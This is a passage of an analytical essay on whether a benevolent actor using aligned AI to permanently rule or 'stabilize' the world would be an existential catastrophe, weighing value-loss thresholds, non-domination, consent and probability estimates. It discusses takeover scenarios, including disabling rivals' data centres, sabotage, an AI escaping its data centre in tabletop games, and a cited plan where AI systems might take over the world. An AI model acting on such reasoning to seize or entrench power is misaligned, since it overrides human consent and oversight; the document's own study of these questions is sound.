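| **Continued reflection** | No clear answer | No, if potential means the best future still open | Depends on how well the ruler reflects |
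| **No growth** | Yes: a crunch, or permanent stagnation | Yes, if our potential is much greater than what we have now | Depends on whether a larger civilization is a better one |

**Fixed values.** Bostrom concedes that "Unless we know what is 'desirable', we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks." Aird (2020), in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, quotes Ord's examples of desired dystopias, including "worlds that forever fail to recognise some key form of harm or injustice".

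Suppose that a ruler's permanent laws treat digital minds as property, and that these minds are conscious and outnumber humans a thousand to one. Humans might have excellent lives and see nothing wrong, while nearly everyone capable of suffering had no protection. If digital minds are not conscious, the same laws do no such harm. Whether this rule is an existential catastrophe therefore depends on whether digital minds are conscious, a question the ruler has stopped anyone from reopening.

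If the ruler only protects humanity, by banning a few weapons and unsafe AI, almost everything worth having remains possible. Protection could even be a eucatastrophe, for which Greaves requires a gain comparable to the existing expected value. For example, if a free future would be worth 50 on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100, and the ruler raises humanity's chance of surviving to enjoy it from 40% to 95%, the expected value of the future rises from 20 to 47.5. That gain of 27.5 is larger than the original expected value.

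A broader ban could change the answer. Forbidding all AI smarter than people might permanently prevent most of what technology could achieve, and Ord gives "an irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress" as an example of an existential catastrophe.

Even a temporary ban could count as an existential catastrophe on one view of what is desirable. Bostrom considers the possibility that much of the value of a posthuman world comes from letting people alive today share in it. If so, delaying a smooth transition by eighty years would be a major loss, because nearly all of them would be dead by then, barring a breakthrough in life extension. He raises this as a problem for moral philosophy and does not try to solve it.

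If the ruler keeps reflecting on which future to choose, the best futures stay open for as long as the ruler can choose them, even if the ruler never does. Aird distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. By this distinction, a ruler could deliberate badly for a million years without causing an existential catastrophe, which seems much too lenient a standard.

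Ord has also considered defining potential as what we could expect if humanity acted as well as possible. Greaves objects that this would excuse the regimes people worry about, since any dictator could in principle behave better. Using expected value avoids this problem, but it requires knowing how likely this particular ruler is to reflect well, which nobody knows. Little evidence supports the claim that secure rulers improve with time.

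Bostrom's definitions fit a no-growth regime best. His 2013 categories include "plateauing", in which progress levels off somewhere above the present but far below technological maturity. Ord compares settling for the present to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately but may lose most of what their life could have been.

How much value this regime would lose depends on how value grows with population. Suppose the regime keeps ten billion people on Earth, while a civilization free to spread through space could support ten trillion equally happy people for just as long. If every happy life adds the same amount of value, the regime achieves 0.1% of what was possible. If each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount, ten billion people count for 10 and ten trillion for 13, so the regime achieves 77%. Losing 99.9% of the possible value is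 a catastrophe on almost any threshold, but losing 23% is on hardly any, so people who agree on every fact about the regime could still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

### How kindness could cost most of the future

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, gives the most developed argument that a pleasant future could be a disastrous waste. MacAskill does not make it about benevolent rulers in particular, but it applies to them as follows:

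1. Present moral views are probably seriously mistaken.
2. Very good futures are a narrow target, so even a few serious mistakes could cost most of the value available.
3. Permanent rule by those views would stop people from correcting the mistakes.

History supports the first premise. In 1700 most societies accepted slavery, and a kind ruler who made the moral views of the time permanent would have kept it. We have no good reason to think that moral progress is now complete. MacAskill thinks we should assume we have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like", and that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. The premise does not require objective moral truths, since someone who thinks morality is a matter of preference can still worry that the ruler will make permanent some preferences that even the ruler would have given up after careful thought.

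The second premise is the important one. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future *near-best* if it achieves at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. One reason such futures might be rare is that a future's value may behave like a product of several factors instead of a sum. If a regime scores 100% on four things that matter and 20% on a fifth, such as how it treats digital minds, the average is 84% but the product is 20%.

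They compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew is more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, if the ship can navigate, and if it can send out smaller boats to search. A ruler with fixed values prevents society from changing course, and any permanent ruler can stop smaller groups from exploring alternatives. In a freer world, a minority with better moral views might achieve a great deal by trading with everyone else, but under one ruler it can achieve only what the ruler allows.

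MacAskill and Moorhouse also set aside the possibility that people with the right moral views get their way by force, because they see no reason why such people would be more likely to win. A leader who has just gained a decisive advantage through AI has won something close to a contest of force, and that victory is evidence of good engineering and timing rather than moral insight.

MacAskill roughly estimates that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the future, if we survive, will be worth less than 10% of what it could be. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing every risk to survival would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future (0.2 × 10%). Making the future as good as possible, with the risk to survival unchanged, would gain 72% (0.8 × 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as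 removing the entire 20% risk. By the same reasoning, a ruler who permanently lowered that value from 12.5% to 10% would do as much damage as a one-in-five chance of extinction, and most people might not notice anything wrong.

How persuasive this argument is depends on one's values. According to the *Dystopia* entry, classical utilitarians see an enormous gap between a world designed for the best possible experiences and one where everybody lives like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Someone who thinks a future is very good if everyone in it has a good life will see a much smaller gap.

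The argument can also weaken the case against permanent rule. MacAskill's estimate of less than 10% is for the future in general, not just for futures with a dictator. If free societies would probably miss the target too, a ruler who misses it may leave humanity little worse off than it would otherwise have been.

### How permanent rule could protect the future

Bostrom's work contains much of the opposing case. Humanity cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, because it may not recover from the first serious error. Protection against these risks is also a global public good, which everyone benefits from but few want to provide. He therefore argued in 2002 that respect for national sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk. A singleton could provide this protection for as long as it lasted, so its permanence would be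 an advantage.

It might also prevent whimpers, which people could cause by competing freely, even if they intended no harm. In one of Bostrom's examples, a race to settle space, civilizations that put all their resources into sending out more ships would spread fastest and eventually crowd out those that used some to live well. In another, people hand more and more work to AI systems or copies of minds that turn out not to be conscious. This might leave a technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare matters.

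Bostrom warned that such processes could be difficult or impossible to stop once begun, and that the only feasible way to avoid the outcome may be to prevent them from starting. This is an argument for having somebody in charge before they start.

But the second of the four rulers, who bans only dangerous technology, could not do this, because preventing a whimper might mean deciding who may settle space, which minds people may create and how fast they may multiply. A singleton that protects better against slow dangers has to control more of life, so its moral mistakes can do more harm. The danger is also speculative, since nobody knows whether competition would drive out consciousness.

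A ruler with permanent power could still change their policies. Suppose a regime is worth 20 out of 100 if its policies never change, and there is a 50% chance that its ruler will eventually see what is wrong and open the way to a future worth 90. If we ignore the time lost before then, the regime's expected value is 55. Whether the ruler remains able and willing to change course may therefore matter more than what they believe when they take power.

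MacAskill proposes *viatopia* as a good intermediate goal: a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He thinks it would plausibly have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. A permanent guardian might keep existential risk low more reliably than anyone else. The other three features would require the guardian to let people argue, experiment and make most of the large choices themselves, so permanent rule is easiest to defend when the ruler uses as little power as possible.

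In the ruler's favour, MacAskill also notes that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than average to be uncoordinated and badly directed. If humanity survived only because somebody took control, its free future would probably have been worth less than we might hope, so humanity lost less when the ruler took that future away.

A narrow and permanent guardian probably would not be an existential catastrophe. A permanent freeze on moral views or on growth would be one if the future could have been many times better than the present and people had a reasonable chance of making it that good. The reflective ruler is the hardest to judge, because the outcome depends on what one person does over a very long time.

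### How much loss is enough?

Suppose a permanent ruler gives humanity a future worth 20% of its potential. It isn't obvious whether losing the other 80% would be an existential catastrophe.

Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but says that most of our potential has to be lost, with "very little" left over. If a fifth remained, the loss might not qualify. Aird would make the definition explicit by requiring the loss of "the vast majority" of our potential. Smaller permanent losses would then be "non-existential trajectory changes", though they may still be very important.

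Not everybody uses the term this way. In *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been*, an EA Forum discussion of a survey, one participant guessed that most people mean a loss of at least 90% of the future's possible value, but thought a colleague would count a loss of as little as 10%. In another comment, a participant found it odd to say that losing 40% was not an existential catastrophe.

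The starting point matters as much as the threshold. The table assumes that humanity is certain to survive under the ruler and that its future would be worth 20, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100. The first row compares the best future open to humanity before and after the takeover. The other rows compare expected values, assuming that without the takeover humanity would have an 80% chance of survival and, if it survived, a future worth 90, 40 or 10.

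| What the ruler replaces | Value before | Change | Catastrophe if the threshold is a 10% loss? | 50%? | 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still open | 100 | −80% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free future worth 90 | 72 | −72% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free future worth 40 | 32 | −38% | Yes | No | No |
| Free future worth 10 | 8 | +150% | No | No | No |

The last row uses MacAskill's illustrative figures. Anyone who accepts them and believes the ruler would deliver 20% of humanity's potential should regard the takeover as a eucatastrophe, even though it rules out four-fifths of the best future that had been possible. Someone who measures potential by the best future still open could agree about everything the ruler would do and still call the takeover a catastrophe at a 50% threshold.

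In every row and at every threshold, the ruler's future is 20 points better than extinction and 80 points worse than the best feasible future. The regime is an existential catastrophe with a threshold of 50% but not with a threshold of 90%, and in both cases it loses four-fifths as much as extinction would. People can therefore disagree about whether to call the regime an existential catastrophe while agreeing about how good or bad it would be.

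This comparison assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, which some people deny. Greaves points out that this assumption is less clearly true on some "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, and on views that give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. People with such views would need a different standard of comparison. Many of them would still regard a permanent oppressive regime as a catastrophe, but they would have less reason to accept even a kind ruler in order to avoid extinction.

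It also matters who applies the definition. *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter on how scholars study existential risk, objects that defining such risk by lost value ties it to one group's values. Under permanent rule, that group might be the government. A ruler who had taken power to prevent existential catastrophe, and who thought the best future required a particular way of life, could treat any serious attempt to live differently as an existential risk.

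Somebody deciding whether to support such a ruler doesn't need the threshold. They need the chance p that humanity would survive without the ruler, and the value F of the future it would then have. Going without the ruler has the higher expected value if p × F is more than 20. F has to be above 25 if the chance of survival is 80%, and above 50 if it is 40%. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 50 as the minimum for a "mostly-great" future.

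## Would such rule be wrong even if it went well?

Judging a ruler by expected value means judging them by the future they bring about. Many people would object even to a ruler who brought about an excellent future, because they think nobody should hold that much power over others or gamble with everyone's lives without asking.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of the first objection. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". Philosophers call the tradition behind this idea republican, a term unrelated here to the American party.

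Pettit arrives at this definition by finding faults in two others. Thomas Hobbes held that you are free if nothing stops you from doing what you want. But then a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, and a ruler could free everyone by making them enjoy obedience. Isaiah Berlin's definition avoids this problem. He compared a person's options to doors, and held that you are free only if nobody closes any of them, even those you don't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who has left every door open but could shut any of them at will. You can go where you like, but only because the doorkeeper lets you. Pettit thinks this "standby" control makes you unfree even if the doorkeeper never uses it.

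The usual illustration is a kindly slave master who, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, these slaves are fairly free, and one becomes freer as he learns to keep his master happy. Most people find that absurd. *Digital Domination* (2025) adds that a slave will shape his behaviour to suit his master, who therefore controls him without doing anything. People living under a kind world ruler might do the same, with scientists avoiding research that the ruler might dislike even if the ruler had never punished anyone for it.

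Republican political theorists object only to arbitrary power. On one account, power is arbitrary unless it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone knows. On another, it is arbitrary unless the people affected control it themselves. Suppose AI enforces a published ban on dangerous training runs, and the leader cannot change its terms. The leader then has little arbitrary power on the first account, but on the second, enforcing the ban is still arbitrary power over everyone who has no say in it. On both accounts, republicans would object to a leader who can rewrite the ban at will.

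Republican theorists would normally respond to an institution with too much power by limiting its mandate or replacing its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this might not work on a superintelligent AI. An independent central bank is tolerable partly because legislators can change its mandate, and occasionally do. A formal right to overrule a superintelligence would mean little if people lacked the practical ability to use it. The same seems true of a right to overrule a human ruler whose superintelligence obeys nobody else.

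Some critics think that non-domination is only an obscure name for safety from interference, and that the trouble with a kindly master is that he may change his mind or die. Republicans reply that people can be made safer from a master by improving his character or by reducing his power over them, but that only reducing his power makes them free. The two sides would disagree about a sovereign AI whose good values could never change. The critics would have no objection left, but Pettit would still object because people would live as they pleased only with the AI's permission.

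Another criticism is that domination is sometimes good for people, as when loving parents have power over a small child. Someone might say that people would be like children next to a superintelligence. But parents are supposed to prepare their children to do without them, and a permanent ruler would never complete that preparation.

Someone who holds the extreme view that having no master is most of what makes life worth living should call permanent rule a catastrophe, however comfortable it is. Many republicans also value other things, including being left alone, and think domination comes in degrees. For them, lasting rule by a kind leader would be a serious wrong but not a catastrophe, and a narrow ban that outsiders could revise would be a drawback to weigh against the danger it prevents.

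### Consent and democratic legitimacy

Another objection is that nobody agreed to be ruled. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a government is legitimate only if the governed consent to it, and that people can consent silently by staying in a country. David Hume replied that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard when the only way off is to jump into the sea. Hume's reply is stronger against a world ruler, because people would have no other country to move to.

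If legitimacy strictly required consent, a leader who stabilized the world would be illegitimate, but so would nearly every state in history, because hardly anyone has ever agreed to their government. Most people accept a weaker standard, democratic legitimacy, which requires that people have a fair say in decisions and can change them later. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, asks that any system for governing AI be at least representative, transparent and accountable. A secret plan to disable rival projects would meet none of these requirements, even if the planners were kind and the plan worked.

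It is unclear what people would authorize if asked. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the wording. Yet the elected government rejected a slowdown, and President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A company could cite the polls to justify forcing a slowdown or the president to justify racing ahead. Neither would give it authority from the rest of the world, and people who want AI to slow down do not necessarily want one company to stop it by force.

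In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and governments. Like Katzke and Futerman, they see the AI race as a problem of trust. On this view, the world needs assurance, through verification and a witness every side believes, rather than a single world power. Evaluators chosen by the companies cannot be that witness, because they judge the companies by the companies' own thresholds. An assembly might be more credible, but it could not close a data centre in a country that ignored it.

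Acting without democratic legitimacy is usually wrong but not catastrophic, and people can partly repair the wrong. If a leader acted without permission and then held an honest vote that could undo the act, the wrong would be much smaller than if nobody ever got to vote. The wrong is far more serious if the act also removes people's ability to reverse it.

### Gambling with everyone's lives

Stabilization could also go wrong and kill people who never agreed to take part, and Yudkowsky's standard for a pivotal act allows a large risk of that. Many would say that nobody may impose such a risk on everyone without everyone's authorization, even if stabilization succeeds.

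The writer Émile Torres makes this argument against AI companies in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026). Torres imagines the head of a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing a new compound that might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company, so Torres asks why they tolerate AI executives who describe a danger to all of humanity.

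The comparison is persuasive, but "everyone's authorization" cannot mean that each person has a veto. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of objecting, about 8,000 would object, and nobody could do anything that affected the whole world. A universal veto would rule out the MIRI treaty as well as the race. We also let drivers and airlines put strangers at some risk, under rules that a legislature can change. The reasonable version of the demand therefore requires a fair public process to approve such a risk, and the bigger the risk, the stronger the approval should be.

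On this version, taking a large risk of killing everyone is a grave wrong even if nobody dies. Taking the risk is not a catastrophe if it turns out well, though someone who took many such risks would eventually cause one. Taking a very small risk that greatly reduced a larger danger would be closer to a drawback to weigh against the benefit.

### Charges against the AI companies

Critics of the companies often combine claims about what their leaders want with claims about what they have a right to do.

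The critics disagree about the leaders' motives. Torres thinks the leaders don't care what the public wants, because they dream of uploading their minds to computers and colonizing space. Torres calls the ideology behind this TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of movements that includes transhumanism and longtermism. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), thinks they want money. He argues that warnings of extinction let companies pose as "reluctant guardians", a role that calls for enormous investment and little regulation. Karpf thinks Amodei's worries are sincere but come second to his commercial ambitions, since they did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

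These claims are hard to test, because a person can both fear AI and want to get rich from it. O'Sullivan's best evidence is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. This shows a board could not control its chief executive when a lot of money was at stake, whatever his motives were. O'Sullivan, whose essay appeared seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, is less convincing when he treats dangerous AI as a distraction from present harms such as surveillance and the treatment of warehouse workers.

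Torres, O'Sullivan and Lovely make claims about legitimacy that don't depend on a leader's motives. Torres calls it "a form of tyranny" to build such a powerful technology without people's permission. O'Sullivan argues that whether to pursue AGI is a choice about values, which the public can make without understanding the engineering, just as people can debate transport policy without knowing how engines work. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, says that a legitimate process would begin with the question of whether to build the technology at all. He compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who is first to develop nuclear weapons and is merely open to governments having a say in their use.

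*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) shows most clearly why good intentions are not enough. Karpf points out that supervisors inside banks have power only because the government can punish the banks. Without that threat, he expects evaluators inside AI companies to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He too wants AI to slow down, but through strictly enforced laws that make companies liable when their products hack other people's systems.

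Amodei gave a partial answer in a CBS interview that Lovely quotes. He said he was open to oversight or "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments, but worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a company could. Pettit would probably share that worry. But Amodei also said joint governance would take years, and until then his company and its rivals will keep making the decisions.

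### Rescue without permission

Defenders of a benevolent leader can argue that emergencies sometimes justify acting without consent. A doctor does not need consent to operate on an unconscious patient who is bleeding to death. Few people now defend the Lord Mayor of London for hesitating to pull down houses in the path of the 1666 fire, reportedly because he did not have the owners' consent. The fire went on to destroy about 13,000 houses.

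But the doctor can't ask the patient and can assume the patient would agree, whereas an AI leader could ask most of the people they want to save. And pulling down a street would not have entitled the mayor to rule London for the rest of his life. O'Sullivan warns that talk of extinction makes public debate seem "a luxury we cannot afford". The leader who declares the emergency would also gain power from it.

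One way to reduce the conflict is to ask people before the emergency comes. The forum post *what an ai citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens' assemblies set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials could act quickly within them. Asking the whole world first would be much harder. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, in which Landemore again argues for a global assembly, concedes that there may not be enough time for the full process.

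A second reply is that a narrow, temporary act dominates people less than lasting rule does. This is right if the power ends. But on Pettit's view, domination depends on what the leader could do, so a company that destroyed one dangerous project and kept its own AI would still dominate everyone unless someone else could take that power away.

The third reply, and the most awkward for critics of stabilization, is that leaving everyone free to build dangerous AI also imposes a risk without consent, so doing nothing is not a neutral choice. A developer whose AI might kill everyone has a power over other people that they never granted and do not control. Torres and Pettit both give us reason to want that developer stopped.

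This justifies less than it may seem to. If a neighbour is building a bomb, you may be entitled to stop him, but not to search every house in the city indefinitely. Closing a reckless AI project mostly restricts the people who run it, while monitoring every chip and researcher restricts billions of people who have put nobody at risk.

### A rescue that most people would refuse

Suppose a company with aligned AI believes there is a 60% chance that a rival's project will kill everyone within a year. The company can prevent this only by disabling every large AI data centre in the world, which has a 5% chance of starting a chain of events that kills everyone. If people were asked whether the company should do it, 70% would say no.

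It matters why they would refuse. They might not believe in the danger, or they might believe in it and still prefer the risk to living under a company that can do such things.

| View | Most people doubt the danger | Most people accept the danger and still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Only outcomes matter** | Act, unless the company's estimate is very unreliable | Act, if life afterwards would be good enough |
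| **Non-domination** | Act only if others can then take the power away | The same, with more reason to hold back |
| **Strict consent** | Do not act | Do not act |
| **Democratic legitimacy** | Publish the evidence and ask governments to act | Accept the refusal and keep arguing |
| **Shared risks need public approval** | Seek approval, although the act would cut everyone's risk | Do not act |
| **Emergency rescue** | Act if there is no time to persuade people, then give up the power and stand trial | No clear answer |

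The first row permits action on weak evidence. Suppose the danger is 60% if the company is right and 2% if the doubters are. If only survival counts, acting is better whenever the company has more than about a 5% chance of being right. A company that reasoned this way could override nearly everyone based on a theory it thought was probably false. With several such companies, the unilateralist's curse applies, so even people who care only about outcomes have good reason to want a rule against acting alone.

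Requiring strict consent has the opposite problem. If the majority refuses to be saved, the rescuer must also abandon the 30% who want to be saved and more than two billion children whom nobody would ask, because the rescuer cannot save them separately. The rescue view therefore gives no clear answer when most people understand the danger and refuse anyway, since respecting their choice means letting the others die.

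If the majority is mistaken and there is no time to change its mind, acting once seems easier to justify than standing by. Extinction would also end everyone's freedom and every chance of a later vote. But this would excuse only the rescue, and the company would wrong people again if it kept the power afterwards.

A real company would not know the figures in this example. It would have to estimate the danger from its own models, judge for itself that no gentler plan would work, and guess how people would vote. It would also have a strong stake in each of these judgments.

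## How much does this possibility lower the overall risk?

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a benevolent leader, or to try to become one, needs to know roughly how likely the plan is to work. One way to estimate this is to assign a probability to each condition in the chain and multiply the probabilities. The table shows this calculation for two illustrative sets of figures, treating the last two conditions as one.

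| Condition | Low estimate | High estimate | Low total if only this step improves to the high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor gains a decisive lead in time | 30% | 60% | 4.3% |
| Its AI is aligned | 60% | 90% | 3.2% |
| It is benevolent | 50% | 90% | 3.9% |
| It acts and succeeds | 40% | 80% | 4.3% |
| The result lasts and is not itself a catastrophe | 60% | 90% | 3.2% |
| **All five** | **2%** | **35%** | |

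None of the high estimates is more than twice the low one, but the totals differ by a factor of 16.

Each figure is conditional on the steps above it having gone well. For example, the 50% for benevolence is the share of benevolent actors among those that already have a decisive lead and an aligned AI, not among companies or politicians in general.

The risk falls by less than this total, because some of the worlds a leader stabilizes would have avoided catastrophe anyway. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if no leader appears, and leaders are equally likely to appear in safe and dangerous worlds. A 35% chance of a successful leader then cuts the risk by 10.5 percentage points, to 19.5%. A 2% chance cuts it by about 0.6 points.

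Splitting an outcome into many supposedly necessary steps can make it look less likely than it is. By asking people for a probability at each step, you can get a tiny number for almost any outcome. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy" in his notes to *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a play-money prediction market. He also warns that listing many alternative routes to an outcome can make it look more likely than it is. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* adds that forecasts built as a conjunction of claims can miss important dangers. Such forecasts can also miss ways to avoid catastrophe, such as a leader with only a modest lead persuading its rivals to stop.

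### When the conditions go together

If you think the low and high estimates are equally likely to be right, the overall chance is the average of the two totals, about 19%. Averaging the estimates at each step (45%, 75%, 70%, 60% and 75%) and multiplying them gives only 11%. That is too low because if a leader gets through the early steps, the high estimates are probably the right ones, so the later steps are more likely to succeed than their averages. Soares's point that a competent world would solve many of its problems together therefore also strengthens the case that a leader could succeed.

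With other conditions, meeting one makes another less likely. For example, half of the serious contenders might be careful and half reckless. Careful ones might have a 20% chance of gaining a decisive lead and a 90% chance of aligning their AI, while reckless ones might have a 40% chance of gaining the lead and a 30% chance of aligning theirs. The average chance of alignment would be 60% across all contenders but only 50% among those who gain the lead, because most of them would be reckless.

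Similarly, a benevolent leader may hesitate to force a ban on countries that object, so the leaders most willing to act may be less scrupulous.

### Three accounting errors

One error is to count every successful stabilization as safe. The first four low estimates multiply to 3.6%, so stopping there overstates the chance of a good result by two-thirds. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he recalled a game in which the AI was aligned but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Someone counting only AI takeovers would record that game as a success. The total also has to reflect a separate judgment about how bad a regime must be to count as a catastrophe.

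People can also forget the catastrophes that happen before the leader is in control. If 10 of the 30 percentage points of risk come before anyone could stabilize the world, even a perfect leader could remove only the other 20. The 35% chance of success would then lower the risk by about 8 points instead of 10.5. In Kokotajlo's exercises, presidents often let the situation get out of control and tried to shut everything down only after an incident, such as an AI escaping from its data centre. By then it was usually too late.

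The third error is to treat a failed attempt as harmless. A failed attempt could provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect, end with a misaligned AI built in haste, or leave powerful weapons or surveillance systems for somebody worse to use.

### When an attempt lowers the risk

Let r be the risk without an attempt, r′ the risk after a failed attempt, and s the chance that the attempt succeeds. If success removes all the risk, an attempt lowers the risk only when

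(1 − s) × r′ < r

If r is 30% and r′ is 50%, s must be above 40% for the overall risk to fall. If success still leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe, for instance because the new regime might itself be catastrophic, s must be above 50%.

The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the world is without an attempt.

| Risk without an attempt | Risk after a failed attempt | Chance of success needed |
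|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 80% |
| 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 80% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

This helps explain why the people most worried about AI have been the most willing to consider drastic acts. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely should accept a plan with a one-in-five chance of working, even if failure would kill everyone. The same plan should appall someone who puts the risk at 5%, even if the two agree about everything it involves.

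The chance of success also depends on how far the actor has already come. A benevolent leader with a decisive lead and an aligned AI faces only the last two steps in the chain. Assuming it tries, its chance of success is 24% on the low estimates and 72% on the high ones. So on the low estimates, even this leader should hold back if it needs a 40% chance of success to justify trying.

A project just starting out can fail at any step. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if nobody gains a decisive lead, 100% if the leader's AI is misaligned, and 50% if the leader fails in any other way after gaining the lead.

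| | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody can gain a decisive lead | 30% |
| High estimates | 27.5% |
| Low estimates | 41% |
| Low estimates, but a 60% chance of a decisive lead | 52% |
| Low estimates, but a 90% chance of alignment | 36% |
| Low estimates, with any one of the last three steps improved | 40% |

On the high estimates, a 35% chance of success now lowers the risk by only 2.5 points, about a quarter of the reduction it seemed to offer before. On the low estimates, the possibility of a decisive lead raises the risk, and making such a lead more likely raises it further. Alignment matters most because failure there does the most harm. Benevolence would matter more if we assumed that a selfish ruler was worse than a kind one who fails.

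These results depend on the invented figures, but not entirely on the 50%. If those other failures were no more dangerous than having no leader, the overall risk would be 24% on the high estimates and 38% on the low ones.

The comparison changes if somebody will gain a decisive lead whatever happens. Under the same assumptions, the risk is 66% if the winner fits the low estimates and 26% if the winner fits the high ones. Replacing a careless or selfish winner with a careful and benevolent one would then be well worthwhile. This is the best argument for a good actor to seek the lead, but it works only if the actor really is better than its rivals and does not become careless to beat them.

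### Where published work puts this outcome

No published forecast seems to give a probability that a benevolent leader will stabilize the world. The 23% estimate for rule by fewer than 25 people includes both good and bad rulers, and other estimates are for related outcomes.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), list four main ways in which humanity might survive AI:

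- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some of it would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it.

They estimate each story's chance of working on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, then multiply the chances of failure to get the risk that humanity is destroyed. That risk is 6.25% if each story has a 50% chance of working, 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. They argue that the risk is significant, at least about 5%.

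None of the four survival stories that Cappelen and his co-authors describe is about a single leader stabilizing the world. They treat a ban as something the whole world has to agree on, because one developer that stops will not stop its rivals. A leader who used powerful AI to find and disable everyone else's would come closest to their oversight story. They allow for "other survival stories", but it would be a mistake to add the leader as a fifth independent layer, because that layer would matter only if alignment had failed, and the leader needs an aligned AI.

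A leader could raise the chance that alignment works, because it may then be enough for the leader's own AI to be safe. If a leader raised that chance from 50% to 60%, the overall risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

A careful leader might also weaken another layer of protection by making a ban on AI research less likely. Cappelen and his co-authors imagine that safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. A leader who prevents small disasters but not a large one could likewise remove the warning that might have led to a ban.

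Cappelen and colleagues also judge survival over a few thousand years, which is a hard test for any stabilizer. A ban with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. In their responses to critics, they add that nation-states pose a serious risk of causing extinction-level catastrophes over thousands of years. But their definition of survival is generous, since it includes a world in which AI holds political control, as long as people keep a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives.

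*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a forum post summarizing a rough draft plan, describes how a single leading company might stabilize the world. The plan is for a responsible company that has a lead of 1 to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several months. The company eventually hands the management of AI development to its AI systems, which could then prevent misaligned superintelligence by sharing an alignment method that adds little overhead with competitors, outracing them, or stopping them through regulation or sabotage, which might include taking over the world. The post gives no probabilities for these routes, but calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan. It also suggests that the company might do best to let itself be overtaken, put all its resources into safety research, and give the results to whoever is ahead.

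Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of AI takeover under plans with different amounts of political support. The risk is 7% with strong international cooperation that gains ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Between these are a plan in which the American government secures one to three years of lead time and another in which a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. These estimates suggest that extra time is very valuable and that cooperation is the safest way to get it. But they cover only takeover by AI, so they leave out the risk of a human dictatorship with aligned AI.

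Kokotajlo's group also prefers cooperation. Plan A, the American-Chinese agreement in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and is meant to stop any one project from building an overwhelming lead. The group's Plan B, in which the United States protects its lead by sabotaging Chinese AI, is closer to stabilization by one actor. According to 80,000 Hours, the group gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. Multiplying the 5–20% by the remaining 85% gives a 4–17% chance that the world takes this route and avoids total catastrophe.

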